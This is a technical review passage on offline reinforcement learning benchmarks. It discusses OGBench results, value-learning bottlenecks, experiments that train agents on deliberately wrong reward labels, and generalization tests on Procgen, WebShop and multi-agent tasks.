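D4RL's simpler tasks became too easy to distinguish between good methods, and many researchers have moved to harder ones. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) introduced *OGBench*, a benchmark with 85 datasets for robot walking, object manipulation and drawing. Its longest maze needs about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL's AntMaze. They designed the datasets to require stitching, and for each type of task they aimed to include at least one on which the best method at the time succeeded in 20–30% of attempts.

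OGBench was built for *goal-conditioned* learning, in which a single policy takes a target state as input and has to reach it. Much of the work on ordinary offline learning uses its single-task variants. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes these variants as adding rewards for one fixed goal to the recorded transitions.

The next table gives success rates, in percent, from *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). ReBRAC (2023) extends TD3+BC by penalizing distance from the recorded actions in the critic's target as well as in the actor. FQL and Flow Actor-Critic (FAC) represent behavior with a *flow model*, a generative network that can capture several separate groups of actions that a bell curve would blur together.

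| Task | Cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, task 1 | 0 | 48 | 91 | 80 | 94.0 |
| Ant, large maze, task 3 | 29 | 72 | 51 | 93 | 97.5 |
| Ant, giant maze, task 1 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Humanoid, medium maze, task 3 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 74 | 95.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze, task 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 15.0 |
| Two cubes, task 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 31.5 |
| Scene, task 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

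IQL is now a baseline that newer methods usually beat. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95% over the five large-maze ant tasks, against 53% for IQL. CQL is missing from that comparison and from the one in *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), which does include CODAC, a relative of CQL that learns the whole distribution of returns. All eight methods in *Retimed Bellman Flows* scored 0 on the last task in its table.

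Behavior constraints remain more competitive than these two algorithms. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), an update of ReBRAC, averages 74.8 over ten OGBench categories, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. On the two-cube tasks, however, it scores only 8.3, while the best method scores 40.1. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports that cloning with a flow model succeeded 71% of the time in one goal-conditioned maze, compared with 34% for IQL, a value-learning method, and 25% for ordinary cloning. The type of policy network can therefore matter as much as the kind of pessimism.

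The comparisons in these tables also favor new methods in some ways. *Retimed Bellman Flows* reports its own method at the best checkpoint of each training run and takes most of the other results from an earlier paper. Selecting a checkpoint by its test score requires running the policy in the environment, which would be unsafe in a hospital, for example.

### Is the value function still the weak point?

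By 2024 the usual explanation for disappointing results was that the learned values were still poor. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by separating three possible causes: the value function may be wrong, the step that turns values into a policy may fail to use all the information in them, or the policy may behave badly in states it meets only at test time.

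To separate the first two, they trained value functions without involving a policy, using methods such as IQL and SARSA. SARSA backs up only the value of the next action in the data, so it learns the value of the recorded behavior. In goal-conditioned tasks, contrastive RL replaced SARSA. They extracted three policies from each value function, one by weighted imitation, as in IQL, one by a constrained gradient, as in TD3+BC, and one by sampling candidate actions from a cloned policy, much as in BCQ.

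They then independently varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy. If the score rises only when the policy gets more data, the policy is limiting performance. The experiment took 15,488 training runs in eight environments. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the data sizes. Scores are comparable only within an environment.

| Environment | Value learning | Weighted imitation | Constrained gradient | Sampling |
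|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant, large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant, large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walker, changing the value learner hardly affects the score, but changing the extraction method nearly doubles it. The constrained gradient matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. The large maze is the exception where the value learner matters, because it has to spread a single distant reward through long, poor trajectories, and SARSA's values are useless there.

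Park and colleagues offer several reasons. Weighted imitation can produce only mixtures of recorded actions, whereas the gradient can move the policy a little beyond them towards higher values. Weighted imitation also wastes data, because a record with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few records can dominate. With the smallest dataset, the policy overfitted badly. The stricter form of pessimism therefore often did worse, at least when the values were good enough to follow.

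These results do not mean that extrapolation error is harmless. IQL, SARSA and contrastive RL never use actions outside the dataset in value learning, so they had already excluded the main source of runaway errors. The study did not include ordinary Q-learning, CQL or BCQ, and it compared extraction methods only on continuous actions. Its results show where the remaining performance losses come from once a learner has dealt with extrapolation error.

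To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of a near-optimal expert. They measured the average squared difference on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy reached when it ran. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, let it continue learning online, and tracked all three errors. In many of the tasks, the error on the policy's own states fell while the other two stayed flat. The error on the policy's own states was also the best predictor of the score.

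Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn a nearly optimal policy on states that the data cover. The inference is reasonable, but a flat error shows only that more training did not help. The error could still be large, and the measure is misleading when several actions are equally good. Other results do support their emphasis on unfamiliar states. Data from a noisier expert generally led to better policies because they covered more states, even though the recorded actions were worse. Adjusting the policy's actions at test time to raise the Q-value also improved scores on many tasks.

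Policies that fit the data equally well can behave very differently outside it. Park and colleagues trained cloned policies on the ant maze with two encodings of the robot's position that contained the same information, since each could be converted into the other. The policies had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data but performed very differently when run, because only one encoding led to good actions in unfamiliar states.

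### Why a wrong goal would not show up

All these experiments use correct reward labels and test agents on the same goal they were trained on. In a single-task OGBench maze, the target is always in the same place, so an ant that has learned to run to that part of the maze takes the same route and gets the same score as one that has learned to reach the target. Researchers have distinguished such goals by moving targets and building new game levels, but not in these comparisons. Agents trained on some D4RL datasets behave well even with false reward labels, so a high score may not require correct ones.

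The goal-conditioned version of OGBench is a partial exception. It tests each policy on five targets, so a policy that always ran to the same spot would fail on most of them. But the policy receives the target as an input, and that input means the same thing in training and testing. The benchmark can therefore show whether a policy follows its instructions, but not what it would pursue if the training signal had matched the designers' intention only by coincidence.

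Comparing predicted and actual returns has the same limitation. In the recorded corridor from the previous section, the measured error is zero whichever of the two goals the program has learned. If the coin moves to the left end and the Q-function has learned to value the right end, the Q-function still predicts 0.9 but the program earns 0. Kumar and colleagues' measurement would not detect this large overestimate, because they averaged the predictions over states in the dataset.

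Park and colleagues' study comes closest to this problem because it looks beyond the states in the dataset. But its policies reach unfamiliar states by drifting off the recorded paths, while the task stays the same. The Q-function still favours the intended goal in those states, so following it more closely at test time, as they propose, helps. In the corridor with the moved coin, following a Q-function that values the right end more closely would push the policy more firmly in the wrong direction.

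## Experiments with deliberately wrong reward labels

A good D4RL score shows that an agent learned from its reward labels only if other labels would have given a worse score. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training agents on wrong labels. On many datasets the agents still did well, and some beat agents trained on the true rewards. The guarantees discussed earlier can't explain this, because they apply only to performance under the reward function that produced the labels.

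### The set-up

Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced all the reward labels with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. In Hopper, the true reward is 1 for each step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated labels therefore penalize hopping forward and even staying upright.

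The experiments used these labels to train five algorithms: conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC trains a critic and an actor against each other. The critic learns a Q-function that fits the recorded transitions but rates the policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions, and the actor then improves the policy against that critic. A setting β weights the fit to the data, so a smaller β means more pessimism. PSPI, from Xie and colleagues' work on Bellman-consistent pessimism, is similar, but its critic lowers the policy's estimated value directly, without comparing it to the recorded actions. The decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and a requested return, has no pessimism setting.

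The test covered 15 D4RL datasets, five each for Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged robot) and HalfCheetah (a running robot), and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each result averages ten training runs, and each trained policy was scored by the true reward over 50 episodes. The study trained about 16,000 agents, including those for tuning and side experiments.

### Why false labels can work: a grid with lava and a key

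Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step, and an agent that has reached the key can stay there without a penalty. The dataset holds 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava. The recording stops when an agent touches lava, while the successful episodes run for all 20 steps.

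Behavior cloning copies the most common action and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets a return of 0.92, the best possible, whether the reward labels are true, zero, random or negated.

This happens because the algorithm has no records of the step after the lava, so it assigns the state there a value below the worst return possible under the labels. Suppose the lava comes on the fourth step and the penalty for each recorded action is 0.1/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. With Li and colleagues' rule for the lowest value, the two routes get the following estimates.

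| Labels | Route to the lava | Route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| True | −19.65 | 0.72 |
| Zero | −2.62 | −0.20 |
| Random (on average) | −0.62 | 9.80 |
| Negated | −2.59 | −1.12 |

With negated labels, touching the lava earns +1 and reaching the key earns −1. The route to the key still has the higher value, because the unrecorded state after the lava has a value of −3.6, which outweighs the +1.

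A pessimistic learner favors policies that stay within the data for the whole episode, a tendency Li and colleagues call the *survival instinct*. The learner has to pass the low value of the missing data back through earlier steps, because every action on the way to the lava is recorded and choosing a recorded action at every step is therefore not enough. Behavior cloning does not do this planning.

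### What the theorem requires

In the paper's theory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

maximize over π: return under the labels, subject to π never leaving the data support

The learner still looks for the policy with the highest return under the labels, even if the labels are wrong, but only among policies that satisfy the constraint. Whether the learned policy behaves well depends on which policies those are. A dataset has a *positive data bias* of 1/ε for a class of labels if, for any labels in the class, every solution to the constrained problem has a true return within ε of the best possible.

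The theorem assumes that the learner is pessimistic enough, that the data cover the optimal policy's path, and that the dataset has a positive bias of 1/ε. The learned policy's true return then falls short of the best by at most ε plus a small error, and the policy has only a small chance of leaving the data. Both the error and this chance shrink as pessimism and the amount of data increase.

Li and colleagues call the precise version of "pessimistic enough" *admissibility*. Consider all reward functions that agree with the labels on the recorded states and actions and take any value between −R and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is R-admissible if, with high probability, its policy does almost as well as any policy that the data cover, under all of these reward functions at once. One of them gives a large penalty for leaving the data, so a policy that does well under all of them can rarely leave.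 In a task of H steps with labels between −1 and 1, two policies' labeled returns differ by at most 2H, and Li and colleagues prove that a penalty of 2H + 1 is enough, which is 41 for the grid.

Like Bellman-consistent pessimism, this approach measures performance only from the recorded starting states, so it can't distinguish the two goals in the corridor, though it resembles a hedge against wrong goals because the set contains many different objectives.

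The paper proves admissibility for the model-free algorithms ATAC, PSPI, VI-LCB and PPI/PQI, and for the model-based algorithms ARMOR, CPPO, MOPO and MOReL. VI-LCB subtracts a penalty based on counts, much as pessimistic value iteration does, and PPI/PQI exclude rarely recorded actions. The proofs assume a table of states and actions, and some alter the algorithm slightly, for example by making a model-based method learn the reward. CQL and IQL are not on the list, which is not meant to be complete, but there is reason to doubt that their standard forms are admissible. CQL's penalty and IQL's expectile act only in states with recorded actions, so in a table the state after the lava would keep its initial value under either method.

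### Where positive bias comes from

The paper gives three sources of positive bias. First, labels may differ from the true reward but still rank policies in the same order, so they do no harm. Second, data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias, because an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy. Third, data can have a *length bias*, meaning that longer episodes are closer to optimal, as in the grid. This happens when a person or a safety system stops an episode as soon as it goes badly.

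Positive bias is different from expert data. The grid data has a strong positive bias although four fifths of its episodes are failures. Conversely, suppose an expert makes a terrible move 1% of the time and the recording continues afterwards. Cloning would mostly copy the good moves, but the terrible move is within the data support, so false labels could make a pessimistic learner choose it every time. The soccer records have the same weakness, because if they contain players who tapped the ball on the spot for whole matches, a policy could do only that and stay within the data.

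### Results on the walking and running robots

The table gives ATAC's scores for ten of the 15 D4RL datasets. "Medium-replay" data come from many stages of one agent's training.

| Dataset | Cloning | True labels | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
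| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

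The pattern fits the theory. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so long episodes usually score well. The link is strongest in hopper-medium, where the score is almost proportional to episode length. On that dataset, ATAC did better with every kind of false label than with the true ones. Agents trained on false labels stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the policy that produced the data.

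HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. With false labels, ATAC at best roughly matched cloning on most of these datasets. The medium-expert dataset combines data from a mediocre policy and an expert one, and a learner can stay within the data by following either. With negated labels, ATAC scored 41.0, about the same as the mediocre policy alone. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d also contain many ways to survive, and false labels lowered ATAC's score on them by 18 to 53 points.

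The agents did not learn the intended task from the data. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI with negated labels kept the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps and scored 31.0. A robot that stands still collects 1 point per step, about a third of what an expert collects, so it would get about the same score. With the true labels, which also reward forward speed, PSPI scored 101.4. The data kept the robot from falling, but the negated labels apparently led it to stand still.

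Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm's pessimism separately for every dataset and kind of label, by running candidate policies on the real task and keeping the setting with the best true score. On hopper-medium-replay, they chose a β for ATAC of 100 with true labels, 1 with zero or random labels and 0.1 with negated ones. A lower β means more pessimism, so they used much more of it with the misleading labels. Designers who did not know that their labels were wrong would have had no reason to make this adjustment. The results therefore show what pessimism can achieve when it is well tuned, and a default setting might protect less.

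### Why conservative Q-learning nearly fails on Walker2d

IQL and CQL were less robust than ATAC and PSPI. With false labels on walker2d-medium, IQL scored between 53 and 72, and CQL between 1 and 15. CQL scored about 108 on walker2d-expert with every kind of label, but it did well on almost none of the other walker2d datasets. Giving CQL the same network architecture as ATAC made little difference.

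The false labels may not be the only cause of CQL's poor scores, because Li and colleagues also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls from these datasets. A recorded fall counts as an ending with a known value, so a learner could "stay within the data" by falling over. Without those transitions, falling leads out of the data, as the lava does in the grid. To measure the effect of the deletion alone, they also trained agents on true labels with the falls removed. The next table averages the scores over the four Walker2d datasets other than the expert one, and the last column also averages over the three kinds of false label.

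| Algorithm | True labels, falls kept | True labels, falls removed | False labels, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 71 | 70 | 57 |
| PSPI | 72 | 71 | 57 |
| IQL | 64 | 17 | 39 |
| CQL | 67 | 1 | 4 |

CQL also fails with correct labels once the falls are removed from the data, so false labels are not the main cause of its failure. IQL even does better with the false labels than with the true ones. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals. Another likely cause is that the pessimism of CQL and IQL does not cover unrecorded states. Deleting a fall leaves a state that appears in the data only as a *next* state. Kumar and colleagues observed that backups never evaluate unrecorded states, but they do evaluate this one, so an overestimate of its value can spread to earlier states uncorrected. ATAC's critic searches for the least favorable values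 that fit the data, and a low value for that state fits the data well.

IQL's robustness also has a simpler cause. If every label is zero, every correct value is zero, so every record gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the method reduces to behavior cloning. On hopper-medium, IQL scored 53.1 with zero labels and cloning scored 53.3, and on halfcheetah-medium-replay the scores were 36.1 and 35.9. On hopper-expert, however, IQL with zero labels scored 66.7 and cloning scored 110.6, so errors in the learned values can lower the score even when the labels contain no information.

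These results matter for CQL and IQL because the evidence for the survival instinct comes mostly from less widely used algorithms. CQL and IQL keep a policy near the recorded actions, which often works about as well as cloning, but they don't reliably keep the policy in recorded states over a long episode.

### Reaching goals with a robot arm

The Meta-World tasks include pressing a button, opening a door and inserting a peg. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with heavy noise added. They tested the policies on goal positions that did not appear in the data.

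Here the arm should reach the goal quickly, so good episodes are short. Random and negated labels are never below zero, so failed episodes, which run longer, collect more labeled reward than successful ones. ATAC and PSPI still did as well as cloning or better on most tasks. On the peg task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true labels and 92% with negated ones. The exceptions include opening a drawer, where ATAC did much worse than cloning, although it also did worse than cloning there with true labels.

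CQL's results varied widely between tasks. When the true labels were replaced with negated ones, its success rate went from 88% to 94% at pressing a button but from 82% to zero at opening a door. IQL's success rate generally fell less, though it dropped from 60% to 11% on the peg task.

In the original Meta-World environment, every episode lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally have no positive bias. They again prepared the data, by changing the environment so that reaching the goal ends the episode with a terminal signal. The learner then treats success as a known, permanent ending and a time-out as the point where the data run out. The terminal signal therefore gives the learner information about the goal that the false labels do not contain.

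### Safety without a safety objective

The theorem implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably visit only safe states, whatever the reward labels.

Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a separate signal, the cost, marks unsafe events. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero and trained unmodified ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialized safe-learning algorithm for each task, which had used the full dataset and a limit on total cost. A policy counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1.

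By that standard, ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks, though exactly at the limit on one, PSPI on 6 and the specialized algorithms on 7. Rewards were broadly comparable, although the specialized algorithms got clearly higher rewards on several tasks. All three did poorly on the "circle" tasks, where ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6.0 and the specialized algorithms' cost was between 0.7 and 2.5. These results are preliminary, with only three training runs per setting.

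The method saves designers from having to balance safety against reward during training, but it works only if someone has already identified the unsafe transitions. Deleting those transitions also can't help if every route through the remaining data leads towards danger, which is why the corollary requires that a safe policy exists within the data.

### Measuring how much the data help

Li and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's positive bias by training an algorithm on zero, random and negated labels and taking the worst true return of the three:

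estimated bias = best return / max(best return − worst false-label return, 0)

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst false-label return is 60, the estimate is 100/40 = 2.5. An estimate of 1 means false labels can reduce the return to zero. If the two returns are equal, the estimate is infinite, as it was for ATAC on the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d. With ATAC's scores from the table above and 100 as the best return, the estimate is about 11.8 for hopper-medium and about 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

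The estimate of positive bias depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. On hopper-expert, CQL scored 0.7 with zero labels, which gives an estimate of 1.01, while the estimate from ATAC on the same dataset is infinite. The estimate may also be too high, because it uses only three kinds of labels, while the definition of positive bias considers the worst labels in a whole class. Computing it requires the true returns, so nobody can use it to check a dataset when the intended objective is unknown or too dangerous to test.

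False-label scores are useful for interpreting benchmark results. If an algorithm scores 94 with labels that carry no information about the task, a score of 85 with true labels is no evidence that it can maximize a reward. Li and colleagues recommend reporting false-label scores alongside the usual ones.

### Benchmarks for learning a reward

The problem is especially serious for research on learning rewards. In *preference-based* learning, a person compares pairs of recorded segments, a model infers a reward function from the choices, and an offline algorithm trains on the inferred rewards. Researchers usually assume that the probability of preferring segment 2 to segment 1 is exp(R₂)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R is a segment's total inferred reward. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-reward segment is 73%. A reward model that has learned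 nothing gives every segment the same total and predicts 50%, but on a biased dataset, training on its rewards can still produce a good policy.

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already looked for benchmark tasks in which an all-zero or constant reward does not do well. The later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), reports that on many D4RL datasets such rewards perform about as well as the true ones, or better. Shin and colleagues conjectured that this happens because learning from expert data amounts to imitation. Li and colleagues, who found this work only after submitting their own paper, proved the conjecture for data from an optimal policy and extended the explanation to poor data.

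Shin and colleagues found that rewards matter when the data vary widely or come from several tasks, so they designed new tests with such data. One dataset recorded a simulated point robot moving between random positions in a maze. A person then compared short segments of these recordings and preferred the counterclockwise ones. The robot learned to circle the maze continuously, although no recorded segment contained a full circuit. With data this varied, the labels determined what the policy did. This makes the method useful for teaching new tasks, but the robot could have learned something else just as effectively from mistaken preferences.

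Later papers have accepted the finding and changed their test data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field needs new datasets on which survival alone does not produce a good policy. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs its main experiments on medium-replay data because random or constant rewards do not work there. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for most of its tests and uses data that agents collected by exploring without reward. These choices support Li and colleagues' account of when labels matter, but none of these papers was designed to test the theory.

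### When the data point the wrong way

Li and colleagues call offline learning *doubly robust*, because a pessimistic learner can succeed if either the labels are correct or the data have a positive bias. The proofs in the earlier sections did not establish this protection against a wrong objective. It comes from the dataset, through decisions about which episodes to stop, which endings to mark as successes and which transitions to delete. In most of these experiments, the people who made those decisions knew the intended task.

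Researchers often advise gathering data that are as varied as possible, because variety improves the best policy that correct labels can produce. But variety also gives a policy more ways to follow false labels while staying within the data. If designers doubt their reward function, a narrower dataset of acceptable behavior may serve them better.

The same mechanism can override a correct reward. Suppose the recording rule in the grid is reversed, so that recordings stop when the agent reaches the key and continue for all 20 steps when it touches the lava. With true labels and the same settings as before, the estimate is −12.27 for the route to the key and −1.29 for the route to the lava, so the agent walks into the lava. Changing the labels may not help. If the penalty for leaving the data is 41, the route to the lava is worth at least −20 whatever its labels, while the route to the key,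 with nine labeled steps followed by the penalty, is worth at most 9 − 41 = −32.

This could easily happen with hospital records, which often end when a patient recovers and goes home but continue for patients who stay ill. If nobody marks discharge as a good ending, a strongly pessimistic learner will assign a low value to treatments that lead to discharge.

Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce gender, racial and other social biases in its data, and that these are hard to correct by relabeling the data with a different reward. They advise researchers to document how they collected and cleaned a dataset so that others can judge whether it is suitable for training. Their theory doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that survives, and their experiments included no model-based algorithms or image-based tasks.

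## Tests in environments the data did not contain

Most of the agents in the false-label experiments ran in the environment that had produced their data, where a proxy goal would not be noticeable. Researchers have also tested policies on new game levels and new instructions, which can reveal a proxy goal, but they were studying whether a policy's skill carries over. In the largest comparison, plain imitation did better than the pessimistic methods.

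New environments are hard for these methods because their pessimism applies to recorded states. Park and colleagues traced much of the remaining performance loss to states that a policy reaches only when deployed, and a new level consists almost entirely of such states.

### New levels and new instructions

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for testing offline learning in environments the data did not contain. Half of it uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels, so the levels of one game share their rules but differ in layout and appearance. For each game, the team recorded a million transitions on 200 levels, tuned the algorithms on 50 others and tested the policies on 100 more. The recordings came from PPO, a standard online algorithm trained on the same 200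 levels.

Behavior cloning had a higher average score than BCQ, CQL, IQL and two sequence models on both the training levels and the new ones. None of the six methods matched PPO on either set of levels.

Cloning often does well on expert data, so the team also trained on a mix of expert recordings and recordings from a half-trained agent that scored half as much. In D4RL, pessimistic methods had their clearest lead over cloning on mixtures of this kind. In Procgen, cloning still did best on the new levels, and IQL did poorly even on the levels it had trained on.

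To check whether a faulty implementation had produced this result, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested every method on one level at a time, with 100,000 trajectories per dataset. The methods then ranked as they usually do. The pessimistic methods matched or beat cloning in most games on mixed data, and cloning did best on expert data. The reversal therefore seems to come from training on many levels at once.

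The other half of the benchmark uses WebShop, a simulated online store with more than a million products. The agent reads a request, such as one for white, water-resistant Bluetooth speakers under $50, then searches, clicks and buys. Each new request changes the reward function because a different product earns the full reward. The training data were 452 human demonstrations, and the test used 500 new requests. The team ran only cloning, BCQ and CQL because IQL's loss does not suit a set of available actions that changes from page to page.

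Cloning had the highest average score on both training and new requests. BCQ made perfect purchases slightly more often on the training requests, but cloning made them most often on the new ones. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that BCQ bought only products with a high estimated value, while cloning also bought less certain matches, which can earn partial credit.

### Poor transfer or poor training?

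A policy can score low on new levels because it never learned the training levels well, or because it learned them but didn't generalize. Mediratta and colleagues found that on the mixed data the gap between training and test scores was about the same for every method. They conclude that the methods generalize about equally well, and that the pessimistic ones mainly do worse at fitting varied training data. In Procgen, current algorithms usually underfit. In WebShop the problem was overfitting, since longer training raised scores on old requests and lowered them on new ones.

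Two methods with the same gap between training and test scores may not generalize equally well. If one scores 0.6 in training and 0.4 on new levels, and another scores 0.3 and 0.1, both have a gap of 0.2, but the first keeps two thirds of its score and the second only one third. A small gap can also mean that a method learned little, since one that learns nothing has no gap.

The team also spread the same million transitions over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000, which hardly changed the training scores but clearly raised the scores on new levels. Recording ten times as many transitions from the original 200 levels helped only slightly. The variety of levels may not be the only cause, because the team trained a new PPO agent on each set of levels to record the data. An agent trained on 100,000 levels can't rely on memorizing them, so its recordings may also be better examples to learn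 from.

The benefit of variety conflicts with the lesson of the false-label experiments, which favor narrow data when the labels may be wrong.

Cloning's lead may not hold in general. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on tasks such as fetching shelves in a simulated warehouse. One network architecture was trained with three objectives: cloning, a version of CQL, and a method that, like IQL, keeps its value learning close to the recorded actions. The offline reinforcement learning models generally did better than cloning on new tasks, especially with data of mixed quality. The CQL version was an exception in a food-gathering game, where its scores fell as the number of training tasks rose. Hidaoui and colleagues suspect that the data for that game contained too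 much expert play.

Adding tasks again helped far more than adding transitions. Averaged over four environments, training on many tasks raised scores on new tasks by a factor of 3.2 compared with training on one. Enlarging the network from 116,000 to 13 million parameters also raised both training and test scores in the warehouse. This supports the idea that underfitting explains part of the poor results in Procgen, although the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

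### Scores below random play

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for seven Procgen games, chosen partly because offline methods had done badly on them. Each dataset mixes expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels. The paper's own method, IMAC, trains a model to predict the next image and then lets an agent practice inside that model. The last column of the table gives the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. Keshari (2026) measured these random scores for eight games in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, and three of those games are among the seven here.

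| Game | Cloning | CQL | IQL | BCQ | IMAC | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 4.96 | 4.33 | 6.20 | 3.28 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.14 | 5.15 | – |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 5.78 | – |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 5.41 | – |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 1.89 | 1.45 | 2.21 | 3.87 | – |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 5.61 | 1.17 |

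Cloning beats all three pessimistic methods in every game, though in CoinRun its lead over CQL is within the variation between training runs. In Heist and Miner, the pessimistic methods score well below random play. Each Heist level gives a score of either 0 or 10, so the average scores imply that CQL solves about 3% of new levels and random play about 32%. Keshari used different levels and a different test procedure, so the comparison is rough, but the differences are large.

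Keshari's experiments with PPO suggest how a trained agent can do worse than chance. The tester can either draw each action at random according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with random draws and 0.60 with the most probable action. An agent that always takes its top choice may repeat a failing move forever, whereas some randomness would eventually free it. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate its effect.

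CQL and discrete BCQ normally take the action with the highest value, so they are exposed to the same problem, whereas a cloned policy can sample its actions. Some of cloning's lead could therefore come from how it selects actions rather than from what it learned. But training a value-based agent produces a policy that takes the highest-valued action, so the low score is still a real failure.

Keshari also shows why training and test scores should be compared with random play as well as with each other. After longer training, PPO scored 6.94 on Heist's training levels, well above random play, and 3.00 on new levels, indistinguishable from random play. With less training, and with the agent taking its most probable action, the gap was only 0.71, but both scores were below random play.

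### Pessimism with the wrong shape

Many researchers blame excessive pessimism for poor generalization, and several of the looser penalties described earlier are attempts to address this. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount of pessimism matters less than how it varies across situations.

The argument relies on *symmetry*, a change to a situation that leaves the right decision the same. In the test problem, a two-joint arm has its shoulder at some point on a circle. It must bring its hand to the circle's center by applying torque at the shoulder and elbow. If the whole scene rotates, the same torques still work, and every action keeps its true value. Training covers four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test uses any position on the circle. The learner therefore has to generalize the symmetry from four points to the whole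 circle.

Weltevrede and colleagues study the effect of pessimism separately from the algorithm that produces it by training a network to copy a given set of pessimistic values. They measure pessimism by η, the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic version. The copied values must rank an optimal action first in every training state.

Their Theorem 1 covers pessimistic values that are symmetric, meaning that they are the same in every rotated copy of a training state. If the best optimal action leads the best wrong action by a large enough margin, a very wide network trained on these values acts optimally in new positions with high probability, however large η is. An average over infinitely many such networks would be exactly symmetric if the training data contained every rotation. With only four rotations, the average's values in a new position can be off by at most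 D, which grows with the distance from the nearest training position. A single network differs from that average by at most E with high probability. A margin above 2(D + E) is therefore enough, which is 0.4 when D = 0.15 and E = 0.05.

One step of the published proof does not support the claim about arbitrarily large pessimism. D depends on the absolute size of the values the network copies. The proof replaces the absolute size of the pessimistic values with that of the true values, because pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can be larger in absolute size, as −100 is compared with 1. If a penalty pushes values far below zero, D could grow with the penalty, and the required margin would grow too.

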